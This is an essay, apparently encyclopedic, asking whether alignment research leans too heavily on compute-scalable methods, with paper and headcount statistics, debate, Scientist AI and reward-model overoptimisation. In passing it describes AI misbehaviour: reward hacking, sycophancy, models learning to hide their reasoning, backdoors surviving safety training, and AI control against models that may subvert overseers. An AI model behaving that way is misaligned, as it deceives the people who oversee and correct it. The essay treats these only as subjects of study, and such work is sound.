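# Is alignment research too concentrated on methods that scale with compute?

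## What the question means

AI alignment research is technical work meant to make artificial intelligence systems reliably do what people intend and avoid serious harm. Researchers follow different agendas, each with its own methods and its own account of how it would make AI safe. Most researchers train, test or inspect large neural networks, and many of them expect their methods to improve as computing power ("compute") grows. A much smaller number look for mathematical guarantees, or for a theory of how very capable AI would behave. Whether the field leans too far towards large networks and growing compute is hard to settle, partly because the terms of the question are loose. People use "scales with compute" in at least three senses and "alignment" in at least as many, and "too concentrated" has little meaning without a stated standard.

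### Two families of methods

Methods in the larger family need a trained model to work on. In preference training, people (or AI models standing in for them) compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind the raters preferred. Scalable oversight deals with tasks that people cannot judge unaided. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes its aim as reliable supervision, through labels, reward signals or critiques, for superhuman systems whose actions human evaluators do not fully understand. Interpretability researchers try to work out which internal processes produce a model's behaviour. Red-teamers attack a system to find its failures before someone else does. They usually find some. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AISI, 2026), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, cites one competition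 that produced over 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 commercial models.

The smaller family seeks guarantees or theory. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, a precise written statement of what it must or must not do. A proof covers every case within its assumptions, not just the cases somebody thought to test. Symbolic methods build all or part of a system from explicit rules and logic that a person can read, instead of the millions of learned numbers in a neural network. Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of agency, goals and decision-making, meant to apply to very capable AI. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, describes its track in this area as seeking "durable conceptual progress rather than experimental results on today's models".

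This second group includes both verification engineers and philosophers of agency, whose work may otherwise have little in common. Their results mostly share one feature, which is that they do not depend on ever larger experiments with neural networks. The border between the families is also blurry. Singapore AISI defines verification broadly, as giving justifications or guarantees that a system meets its specification, and includes formal proof, robustness testing and interpretability. All three address the engineer's question "did I build the system right?", but they offer different kinds of evidence. Engineers use the term validation for a separate question, "did I build the right system?" A flawless proof does not answer it, because the specification may leave out something people care about.

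### What "scales with compute" can mean

A compute-scalable method is one whose safety result improves when it uses more compute. The improvement can depend on how the compute is used. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that many attacks on OpenAI's reasoning models succeeded less often when the models used more compute to reason before answering, although making models larger in initial training had done little for robustness.

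People also say that research scales when they mean that it takes a lot of computing resources. Interpretability is the clearest example. One of its main tools in recent years has been the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, ideally ones that a person can name. To build *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of such tools for its Gemma 3 models, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. An earlier, smaller set took about 15% of the compute used to train one of the models under study (Google DeepMind, 2024).

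Using a lot of compute does not in itself make a method's safety results better. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether sparse autoencoders help to detect harmful intent in users' prompts when the prompts differ from those in the training data. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a model's internal activity and need little compute to train. The team then made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. Kantamneni (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found much the same on a wider set of tasks, where adding autoencoders to a collection of simple methods gave no consistent gain over the simple methods alone. By December 2025 the DeepMind team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, and Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*,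 pointed to work at Anthropic in which a simple intervention on a model's internal activity had outperformed more complex ones. These results do not prove that autoencoders would stop improving with more compute, or that they are useless for other purposes, but they do mean that heavy use of compute is poor evidence that a method is compute-scalable.

Sometimes a measured property improves as models grow, without any safety method. To find out how common this is, Ren and colleagues combined a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. They then checked how closely chat models' rankings on various safety benchmarks matched their rankings on that score and on training compute. The rank correlation with training compute was about 83% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and about 80% for MT-Bench, which scores conversations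 in a way designed to match human preferences. A developer who trained a bigger model and did no safety work could expect to do better on both. Safety scores for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, tended to be worse for models trained with more compute, with a correlation of about −67%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures illustrate the problem but should not be taken as current values.

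Whether larger models behave better or worse than smaller ones can depend on the model family. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares smaller and larger models from the same family on tasks where an agent can reach its performance target by taking an unsafe shortcut. Larger models behaved worse in one family and better in another.

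Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, offers a way to make such claims precise. For a given risk, let B be the effort needed to bring the risk down to a fixed level, and let N stand for the capability of the model, measured for instance by its number of parameters. The proposed law is

B(N) = a·N^α

where a is a constant and the exponent α says how fast the effort grows. If the safety budget grows in proportion to N, then an α below 1 means that holding the risk down takes a shrinking share of the budget. An α above 1 means that it takes a growing share, and the developer falls further behind with every larger model. In a reanalysis of public data on text classifiers, Canale found that the compute needed to keep attacks below a 10% success rate grew with an exponent of 0.60, which works out at about four times the effort for a tenfold rise in N. A pilot on open models of between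 0.5 and 72 billion parameters gave −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated dispositions. For sycophancy the estimate was 0.89, with too much uncertainty to say which side of 1 it falls on. A backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, planted during training) survived general safety training at four of the five model sizes.

These are first measurements by one author on open models, and Canale draws no conclusion from them about the most advanced systems. The framework is still useful for separating how severe a risk is from the share of the budget needed to correct it, since a risk can get worse as models grow while that share falls. Each exponent applies to a particular risk, method and test, so "alignment scales" and "alignment does not scale" are both too coarse to be true or false.

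Some work is hard to classify. A mathematician might study what a training method converges to as compute and data grow without limit, and ask whether the resulting system would be safe. This research costs little beyond a salary, but it is about a compute-scalable method, and its conclusions matter only if developers use that method at scale. A survey that sorted researchers by their tools would count the mathematician as a theorist, while one that sorted them by the kind of AI safety they are betting on would group the mathematician with people who work on large models. Formal verification can show the opposite mismatch, since a computer search for proofs can use a great deal of compute.

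### The bitter lesson

The preference for scalable methods has a source outside alignment research. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use growing computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Chess researchers had tried to encode an understanding of the game, but in 1997 a program based on massive search defeated the world champion. The same thing happened in Go some twenty years later, and statistical methods also won in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton argues that building in knowledge always helps in the short term, but that the gains later plateau and the approach even holds back progress. He identifies search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

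Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates two readings of Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson". The hard reading is that scale is all you need. The soft reading is that approaches that relied on computation have historically beaten approaches that relied on human knowledge. Rogers doubts that language models fit even the soft reading, because they learn from text that people wrote. A chess program can generate endless games by playing itself, but nothing similar supplies new facts about the world. Sutton has also called it "an interesting question" whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson.

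The hard reading would leave little reason to fund alignment work that does not scale. The soft reading supports a much weaker conclusion. Sutton's examples come from tasks with a clear score, such as winning a game or recognising a word, and they concern what makes a system capable. Applying the lesson to safety requires a further argument, because a system can become more capable without becoming safer. The lesson also does not clearly count against the smaller family of methods. Automated proof-finding is a form of search, and search is one of the methods that succeeded in Sutton's history. The lesson counts more against hand-written specifications and hand-built symbolic models of the world, because they rely on a person to put the knowledge in.

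### What would make the field overconcentrated

Alignment research is too concentrated on one agenda if moving some people or money from it to another would raise the chance of success. A count of researchers or papers cannot show this by itself, because most people should work on one agenda if it is far more promising than the rest and can absorb them. Economists would compare the agendas' marginal returns, meaning the extra chance of success that one more researcher adds to each.

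Suppose a field has 100 researchers, with 90 on scalable oversight and 10 on formal verification. Suppose also that one more person on oversight would raise the chance of success by 0.05 percentage points, and one more on verification would raise it by 0.02. Then the field has too many people on verification, even though only 10 work on it. If the two numbers were swapped, the field would have too many people on oversight, even if the split were 60 to 40. The returns also change as people move between agendas. The first few researchers on an agenda tend to solve its easy problems, so the tenth person on a small agenda may add more than the ninety-first on a large one. But small agendas can also need a minimum number of people before they produce anything.

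Trends in shares mislead in the same way. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found that between 2020 and 2025, safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers accepted at ten major conferences. The conferences also nearly tripled in size, so the yearly number of safety papers grew more than thirtyfold. An agenda with as many papers in 2025 as in 2020 would therefore have lost over 95% of its share of safety papers. Whether its output is too small depends on what more papers on that agenda would achieve.

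In practice, money is easier to redirect than people, because a new grant does not give a specialist in training large models the skills of a logician. A funder who wants more formal work may have to pay for years of retraining researchers before seeing any results. If powerful AI arrives before then, the investment could return almost nothing, even if the agenda looks promising.

### Competing meanings of alignment

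Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *Position* that people disagree about what success in alignment would be, and distinguish three ideals called alignment. Under "task reliability", an AI system is aligned if it does what its developers want on the tasks they give it. Under "social judiciousness", which applies to systems in use, a system is misaligned if it creates or worsens harmful trends in society. "Takeover avoidance" concerns advanced future AI that might pursue goals of its own against human interests.

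The ideals can conflict. A recommender system that maximises clicks as its designers intended succeeds on task reliability, but it fails on social judiciousness if it makes its users addicted or polarised. Training a model to hallucinate less reduces misinformation, but it also makes the model more competent, which people worried about takeover may not want without other safeguards. Developers may also train a model so that its written reasoning never looks objectionable, which pleases users but can teach the model to hide what it is doing.

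These differences affect which mix of research people want. Preference training serves task reliability almost by definition, and a person who holds that ideal will see little use for agent foundations. Somebody who fears a takeover could object that most of the field only refines the behaviour of current products. The two might agree on how much further research would advance each ideal and still want opposite changes. Common usage slightly favours experimental methods. As Singapore AISI points out, scientists do not yet know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, and so most current research takes alignment to mean that AI behaves as intended. Experiments on existing models can measure behaviour, so experimental methods will tend to look like the natural choice under that working definition.

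Jha and colleagues accept that some techniques, such as filtering training data, help under several ideals at once. They also stress that much of the disagreement among researchers is about facts. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give it low priority presumably think it unlikely. Evidence could in principle narrow that kind of disagreement.

Other critics want to define the field differently. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers by title and abstract, and found that 11% of safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of AI ethics papers. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Abstracts leave things out, so these figures may understate what the full papers discuss, though the gap between the two fields is wide. Silva argues that the usual definition of safety, which focuses on catastrophic risk, builds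 in a judgment about whose harm counts as a catastrophe. If that argument is right, moving researchers from interpretability to formal verification would not address the most neglected problem.

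## How the field is divided now

Nobody keeps a register of alignment researchers, so the size of each agenda can only be estimated roughly. Some estimates come from sorting conference papers by topic, others from listing organisations and guessing how many people work there. In all of them, little work happens outside the study of trained models. Such work makes up between 1% and 2% of safety papers at the main conferences, about 2% of the staff at known safety organisations, and perhaps a tenth of the output in the widest survey. Most of these counts cover "AI safety", which includes some policy research and defences against deliberate misuse as well as alignment.

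### What the conferences accept

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and mid-2026. In one classification, a language model used each paper's title and abstract to label 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety and sort them into 17 subdomains. The number of safety papers accepted per year rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, and the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS.

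Silva's November 2026 classification covers ten conferences through the end of 2025. A rough first pass picked out 3,172 possible safety papers. A second pass kept the 2,182 in which safety was at least as important as any other goal and sorted them into 19 subdomains. The table gives the main subdomains from both counts.

| Subdomain | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 (Silva) |
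|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28.2%) | 761 (34.9%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (19.6%) | 398 (18.2%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (12.8%) | 127 (5.8%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12.3%) | 422 (19.3%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (8.5%) | 124 (5.7%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7.0%) | 113 (5.2%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2.4%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Agent foundations | 27 (1.2%) | 37 (1.7%) |
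| All others | 185 (7.9%) | 189 (8.7%) |

Agent foundations is the only technical subdomain defined by theory rather than by work on trained models, and it is tiny in both counts. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because both classifications relied on DeepSeek models and similar definitions of safety, and Silva's ten conferences include the three in the other count.

The boundaries between subdomains are also imprecise. Silva has less than half as many papers on adversarial robustness as the three-conference count, despite covering more conferences, and a fifth as many on dangerous capabilities. The different periods may explain part of this, since 43% of the papers in the three-conference count date from 2026. The rest is presumably due to differences in how each classifier separated the subdomains. Silva had a second model sort a sample of papers into seven broader groups,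 and the two models agreed on 85% of them. That agreement is high enough to trust the overall picture, but not differences of a few percentage points.

In Silva's data, agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, even though the number of papers rose from six to about eight. Few newcomers to safety research seem to have gone into agent foundations.

Silva also recorded what kind of evidence each paper uses. About 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, such as benchmark scores, and 38% analyse the internals of a model. So at most about 6%, or around 135 papers, could be theory with no measurements, and that 6% also includes the policy papers.

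### Six approaches, or one

One way to put a number on concentration is the effective number of approaches. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the different approaches, then

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

The effective number of approaches is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of papers. Squaring gives large shares most of the weight. The effective number would be 17 if the 17 subdomains were all the same size, and 1 if one of them had every paper. In the three-conference count, interpretability contributes 0.080 to the sum, alignment training 0.039, adversarial robustness 0.016, red-teaming 0.015, and the other 13 subdomains 0.014 combined. The total is 0.164, which gives an effective number of about 6.1, so the field is about as concentrated as one divided equally among six approaches. The same calculation on Silva's 19 subdomains gives a sum of 0.204, or 4.9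 approaches.

The figure of about six, which sounds reasonably varied, depends heavily on how finely the categories are divided. Splitting interpretability into two equal halves would raise it from 6.1 to 8.1 without any researcher changing what they do. Merging red-teaming with adversarial robustness, which overlap a good deal, would lower it to 5.1.

A more serious problem for this question is that small approaches barely affect the measure. If every agent foundations paper disappeared, the effective number would fall only from 6.1 to 6.0.

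Dividing the papers into just two approaches, agent foundations and everything else, gives a very different answer. The effective number of approaches is then 1.02 for the three conferences and 1.03 for Silva's ten, barely above the minimum of 1, which would mean a single approach. Both results are correct because almost everybody at these conferences studies trained models, but they use many different methods to do it.

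Which of the two figures matters depends on the worry. Someone who fears that interpretability will turn out to be a dead end can take some comfort from the 6.1, because plenty of people are training, attacking and supervising models in other ways. For someone who thinks that nothing learned from today's models will hold for much more capable ones, the 1.02 is closer to the truth, because the methods would all share that weakness.

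### Work that conferences do not show

Much safety research appears only as preprints, laboratory reports or posts on specialist forums, and agent foundations researchers use forums more than most. The conference figures therefore understate the amount of theoretical work.

This bias also makes some figures for experimental work too low. AI control research designs protocols for getting useful work out of models that may be trying to subvert their overseers. The three-conference count includes 9 papers on AI control and Silva's includes only 2, but a survey that covers preprints and posts lists 22 outputs from a single year. The bias is therefore partly against theory and partly against any research that is new or done outside universities.

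Formal verification is missing for a different reason. Neither classification has a subdomain for it. Silva deliberately defines reliability as a separate class from safety and puts verification there, along with uncertainty estimation and the robustness of narrow models. Others classify verification as safety research, including Singapore AISI, which lists it among its priorities.

The choice of definition affects how many papers are classified as safety research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used a broad definition that includes verification and robustness. Silva compared the two classifications on 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety. Under Silva's definitions, only 27% counted as safety, while 31% counted as reliability and 32% as general machine learning.

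Leaving out verification undercounts the smaller family of methods, but it is hard to tell by how much. Including every verification paper would overcount it, because a proof about a small image classifier may have no bearing on advanced AI. A fair count would require judging whether each paper's technique is meant for systems that could cause serious harm, a step missing from both classifications.

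### Counting people

One list of technical AI safety organisations, compiled in September 2025, includes 67 active groups with the equivalent of about 604 full-time staff. The first version had a total of 620, partly because it listed one group twice. The compiler searched the web for organisations and estimated each one's staff from team pages, LinkedIn and published work.

Only 13 of these people, about 2% of the total, work on theory or guarantees. Three small agent foundations groups have 8 FTEs between them, the Alignment Research Center has 4 working on theory, and one person at ARIA, a British public research funder, is listed under provably safe AI. The largest agent foundations group on the list, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had 10 FTEs, more than the three remaining groups combined, but is marked as having closed its technical research in 2024.

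The numbers are so small that reclassifying one organization can change the result. LawZero, founded in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design, has 10 FTEs and is in a miscellaneous category that contains about a third of the field. Moving it to the smaller family would raise that family's share from 2% to nearly 4%.

Several other errors also make the 2% figure too low. The list includes few university groups, and most of those work on language models or reinforcement learning, so it leaves out most academics who work on formal methods. It counts ARIA as one person because it covers ARIA's own staff but not the researchers ARIA funds elsewhere. Correcting for these omissions would raise the figure, perhaps to several times 2%, but nobody knows how many academic verification researchers would say they work on AI safety.

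The list may, however, undercount people at the big AI companies. It has about 90 at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta combined, and readers who know the field thought the company figures were low. One of them put Google DeepMind's safety team alone at more than 40, against the 30 on the list. A wider definition would raise the count far more. More than 500 people may work on what some researchers call iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour by repeated training and correction. Most of them are on the teams that turn a newly trained model into a product. Counting 500 people at the companies instead of 90 would cut the share for theory and guarantees from 2% to little more than 1%.

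These product teams count as part of the field if the goal of alignment is making AI do tasks reliably, but most of them probably don't if the goal is preventing an AI takeover.

Total headcounts will also be out of date. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026 alone, though some may not stay in the field. More recent estimates of the total are cruder. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. That is the same order of magnitude as the 2025 list, but it is not broken down by agenda.

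### Counting by agenda

The estimate of 500 comes from an annual review of technical safety research, whose compilers divide the field into about 70 agendas and guess how many people work on many of them. *Methodology*, their account of how they worked, describes a search of preprints, forum posts and link collections from December 2024 to November 2025. They gathered more than 3,000 links, kept between 700 and 800, and then asked 50 researchers to quickly check the parts they knew best. The review is the only one of these counts that covers forum posts, so it is the best available way to correct the conference figures.

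The estimates for each agenda are wide ranges:

- Reverse-engineering the internals of models has 100 to 200 people. Red-teaming, safeguards and capability evaluations have more than 100 each.
- Guaranteed Safe AI has 10 to 100. Its aim is an AI system whose outputs come with a quantified guarantee that they meet a formal specification, given a world model (a mathematical description of the environment).
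- Eight of the nine theory agendas have an estimate, and none of the eight is above 10. The exception is agent foundations, which has no figure at all.

The counts for the theory agendas and the three agendas that aim at safety by construction add up to between 26 and 188 people. Even the top of that range is well below the 500 on iterative alignment alone. These counts can't be converted directly into shares of the field, because *Methodology* allows the same person to appear under several agendas. Because of this overlap, the true number of people outside the large family is probably under 188, unless agent foundations is much bigger than it looks.

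The upper figure also depends largely on one agenda, Guaranteed Safe AI, which accounts for 100 of the 188. The estimate for that agenda ranges from 10 to 100, so its true size is close to unknown. Its contributors are hard to count partly because they are scattered among universities, funders and small companies, and often have other jobs.

The review's lists of outputs have 772 entries across all agendas, excluding the pages on individual companies. Theory accounts for 65 of these and safety by construction for 13, together about 10%. That is several times the share of agent foundations at the conferences, which suggests that the conference counts do miss much of this work.

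The 10% figure is probably too high. The compilers wanted to cover every agenda, so they listed the few entries available for small agendas but only a selection for large ones. They also looked mainly at papers and posts labelled as alignment or safety research, a label that theorists in this area use readily but many academics who work on model robustness do not. The share of output that doesn't study trained models is more likely between the conference figure and 10%. Including verification research that nobody labels as safety would raise that share.

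### A separate divide, between safety and ethics

The field is also divided between AI ethics and safety researchers, a split that has little to do with compute. Ethics researchers study discrimination, privacy violations and other harms to people, often in systems already in use. The two groups overlap less than one might expect given their shared subject.

Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to measure the divide between safety and ethics research. They searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 for safety and ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove false matches, leaving 6,442 papers. They classed each author as safety, ethics or mixed, based on the keywords in that author's papers, and built a network of authors with at least two papers. In this network, 83.1% of the ties joined two people from the same side. If authors had paired up without regard to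 field, the figure would have been roughly half.

The headline figure of 83.1% evidently leaves out mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' ties and 68.2% of ethics authors' ties stay within their own group. Those two figures combine to give exactly 83.1% when counting only ties among pure safety and pure ethics authors. The headline figure therefore describes only those authors, and the split may be much milder for the mixed half of the network.

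In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked at what papers discuss instead of who wrote them. Their 3,555 papers come from the two main ethics conferences and from a safety collection that includes preprints from laboratories. They used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field, and 95.4% fell into the category they call disengagement. They describe this as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scoring can only detect a lack of engagement, not the reason for it. A paper on the internals of a small network may have no reason to bring up discrimination in hiring. A more telling result is that 60% of safety papers and 75% of ethics papers never mention the other field.

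Both studies show that researchers can work on neighbouring problems for years without much contact. They do not show whether experimental and formal researchers are similarly separated, and the two groups might share more authors and ideas than their numbers suggest. Roytburg and Miller's method could test this with a classification that included verification.

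## The case for methods that improve with compute

Most alignment researchers study trained models, perhaps partly because they are easy to run experiments on. Jesse Hoogland, an alignment researcher, argues for this focus in *The Sweet Lesson*, claiming that solutions to AI safety should scale with compute and presenting this as a corollary of the bitter lesson.

Hoogland leaves the intermediate steps unstated, but they are simple. Developers keep adding compute because it makes models more capable. More capable models are harder to supervise, since they produce work that people cannot check and find loopholes that weaker models would miss. If a safety method's strength is fixed, as a human review team's roughly is, models will eventually become too capable for it to handle. A method that gets stronger with compute at least has a chance of keeping up.

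A method that improves with compute has only a chance of keeping up with AI models, because it also has to improve fast enough. Canale's exponents address this by comparing the growth of the safety effort with the growth of the model. The argument also allows for protections that do not need to grow. For example, a correct proof that a program never deletes a certain file holds whether a person or a superhuman AI wrote the program.

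Hoogland lists six lines of research that aim to scale with compute, including deliberative alignment, AI control, debate and Scientist AI. In deliberative alignment, a model reasons about written safety rules before it answers, so it may comply better when it reasons for longer. In AI control, a red team and a blue team play against each other, and longer play gives a more reliable estimate of how often a scheming model would succeed.

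### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two copies of a model defend opposing answers to a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards the copy that convinces the judge. Irving and his coauthors hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

Suppose the dispute is about an argument with a million steps, too many for the judge to read. One debater divides the argument into ten parts and claims they are all correct. The opponent picks the part that looks weakest, the first debater divides that part into ten, and so on. After six rounds, only one step is left for the judge to check. If the argument contains a flaw, a good opponent can lead the debate to it. Each extra round lets the same judge settle an argument ten times as long.

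Irving and colleagues stated the general result in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by how hard they are for an idealised computer. Their judge, working alone, can solve only problems in the class P, roughly the ones a computer can solve quickly. If one debater makes a single statement and nobody replies, the judge can also settle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check once somebody supplies them. With enough rounds and perfect debaters, the judge can settle anything in PSPACE, which most theorists believe is a much larger class.

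More compute therefore allows longer debates and better debaters. Better debaters matter because the theorem assumes perfect play, which training can only approach. Even strong debaters have a known problem with obfuscated arguments, where a dishonest debater may be able to build an argument so tangled that the honest one knows the conclusion is false but cannot find the faulty step. More rounds don't help if the honest debater doesn't know which step to challenge. Hoogland points to a modified protocol, prover-estimator debate, as an attempt to provably avoid this problem.

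### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. One use for it is as a guardrail. Before another AI agent acts, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The estimate is an average over theories of how the world works:

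P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(harm | action, T) × P(T | data)

The sum runs over all theories T, and P(T | data) is the credibility of each theory given the evidence. Suppose only two theories fit the data. One has a credibility of 90% and implies a 0.1% chance of harm, while the other has a credibility of 10% and implies a 30% chance. The weighted average is 0.0009 + 0.03, or about 3.1%. A system that had found only the more credible theory would report 0.1% and might allow the action.

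Real problems have too many possible theories to list, so Bengio plans to train a type of neural network called a GFlowNet to sample theories roughly in proportion to their credibility. More compute means more samples and a better-trained sampler, which makes the system less likely to miss an improbable theory under which an action is dangerous. In a 2025 passage that Hoogland quotes, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the method "converges to the correct prediction" as compute increases.

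"Correct" has to mean correct given the data and the system's starting assumptions. If no theory that the system can express describes the danger, more searching will not reveal it. The guardrail's cost is also an open question. Bengio expects the guardrail to scale competitively with the agent it monitors. It would need to, because developers would be tempted to switch off a guardrail that cost several times as much as the agent.

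### Safe in the limit

A method can improve with compute for a long time and still end up unsafe. Hoogland therefore adds the condition that the ideal limit of the procedure should itself be safe. For debate, the limit is perfect play by both sides, and researchers have to show that honesty wins under perfect play. For Scientist AI, the limit is the exact average over theories.

This condition gives theorists a good deal to do. Drawing on a talk by Irving, Hoogland suggests that theorists should work out what a method does with unlimited compute and data, while experimenters check whether the theory's assumptions hold in practice, for instance whether training has converged. Earlier AI safety theorists also studied ideal limits, but of reasoning and agency in general. They described what an ideal predictor or decision-maker should be like and looked for mathematics to match. Researchers now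 know roughly what kinds of system advanced AI may consist of, so they can study the limits of the training methods that developers actually use.

Hoogland thinks the field probably needs both kinds of theory, because developers who keep scaling might suddenly get close to a limit nobody has analysed. So even this argument for compute-scalable methods does not support a field made up almost entirely of experimenters. Under this argument, the mathematician from the opening section, who studies what a training method converges to, would have a central role.

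Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that alignment needs ways to turn compute into better intent-following, honesty and monitoring. He expects that finding them will take many rounds of experiments, not just one clever idea. AI can help with these experiments, but Barak does not think current alignment is good enough to hand the problem over to automated researchers. He also argues that people can't wait for AI to solve it, because developers will keep deploying models where more is at stake.

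The graphs are "fake" because they show Barak's intuitions instead of data. In one, alignment improves as models become more capable, but too slowly to match the rising stakes. Barak is somewhat reassured that alignment is still improving even though models have arguably passed the point where people can supervise them reliably. One reason is that developers can use models to monitor other models, which works because today's models show little scheming or collusion. Barak warns that if that changed, it would be hard even to measure alignment, and the rounds of experiments would lose much of their value.

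### Too much optimisation

Preference training shows why the limit matters. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the main model to score well on it. The reward model is only an approximation, so the main model will learn to exploit the reward model's errors if it is trained hard enough.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let one large reward model stand in for human judgement and called its score the gold reward. Then they trained smaller proxy models on its labels and optimised answers against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. When they simply generated many answers and kept the one the proxy liked best, the gold reward followed the formula

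R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. The distance d measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from those of the original model. (It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, the formula gives no gain over the original model, and beyond it the answers get worse than if nobody had optimised them.

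The effect of more compute depends on where it goes. Beyond the peak, more optimization against a fixed reward model makes the result worse, which looks like a direct counterexample to Hoogland. But as a commenter on *The Sweet Lesson* pointed out, Gao and colleagues also found that a larger reward model diverged less from the gold reward when the main model stayed the same size. Preference training with a fixed reward model also fails Hoogland's condition, because its limit is whatever the reward model happens to score highest.

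That reply is sound, but developers have not yet found a good enough judge. Barak lists reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how developers score it, among the unsolved problems. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning (training that rewards models for results) to improve safety after a series of incidents. Companies would be unlikely to do that if they could solve the problem by adding compute to the judge.

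### Progress that needs no safety research

Another objection is that some of the progress would happen anyway. Ren and colleagues found that scores on several safety benchmarks rise with general capability. A scalable safety method could therefore get credit for gains that came from a bigger model, and researchers who work on one of these benchmarks may add little.

Hoogland answers in a footnote that Ren and colleagues want researchers to choose problems that scaling does not already solve, whereas Hoogland is describing what the solutions to those problems should look like. The two pieces of advice are compatible. Sycophancy, for example, needs dedicated research because scaling does not cure it, and a good remedy would improve with compute.

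In practice, it is hard to tell the two kinds of progress apart. A reasonable test is to keep the model fixed and change only the effort spent on safety. The work of Zaremba and colleagues meets this test because it varied how much the same models reasoned. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, also kept the model fixed while AI agents looked for better training methods, and rejected any method that clearly reduced general capability. Barak's observation that more capable models are also better aligned does not meet the test, since newer models differ from older ones in both capability and safety training. Even if the observation is true, we can learn little from it about how much the safety research contributed.

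### From current models to much stronger ones

Many researchers doubt that what works on today's models will work on AI far more capable than people. A forum post, *PSA*, made the disagreement public by claiming that almost nobody is directly working on aligning superintelligent AI. It counted the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind and a few others as exceptions. It classed evaluations, AI control and much other work as indirect, and said it was not calling that work a mistake. After complaints, its authors conceded that the original title had been needlessly provocative.

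One critic in the comments estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, which is a large part of the field according to the 2025 list of organisations. The two sides mostly disagree about whether to count people who improve current models, which depends on whether their results will apply to later models.

A commenter who explained the pessimistic view, without fully endorsing it, gave a good reason for doubt. People trying to align current systems will tend to pick whatever works best now, and the easiest successes are likely to depend on the model being weak. For example, a human reviewer can catch a model's lies only if the model lies badly enough. This selection effect could mislead the whole field even if every published result were correct. Another commenter added that researchers cannot safely build a superintelligence to test whether their methods work on it.

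The critic replied that much of the incremental work is likely to stay useful. Supervision techniques, the study of how training generalises, and interpretability all address problems that stronger models will have too. The task may also be easier than the pessimists assume. Another commenter pointed out that a method that works at any level of capability is much harder to find than one that works for the first superintelligent systems. The easier method could be enough if those systems had time to work out how to align their successors.

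This is probably the main crux. If capability rises gradually, researchers can test each method on a model only slightly stronger than the last and fix what breaks. If it jumps, or if the first serious failure is irreversible, success on earlier models is much weaker evidence that a method will keep working. The critic accepted "a real chance" that incremental methods will break down during an intelligence explosion, and thought machine-learning researchers and policymakers predictably underrate foundational work. So a person can reject the claims in *PSA* and still want more people working on theory. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post that began as an internal document at Anthropic, evhub (2025) likewise called most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

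### How well alignment training generalises

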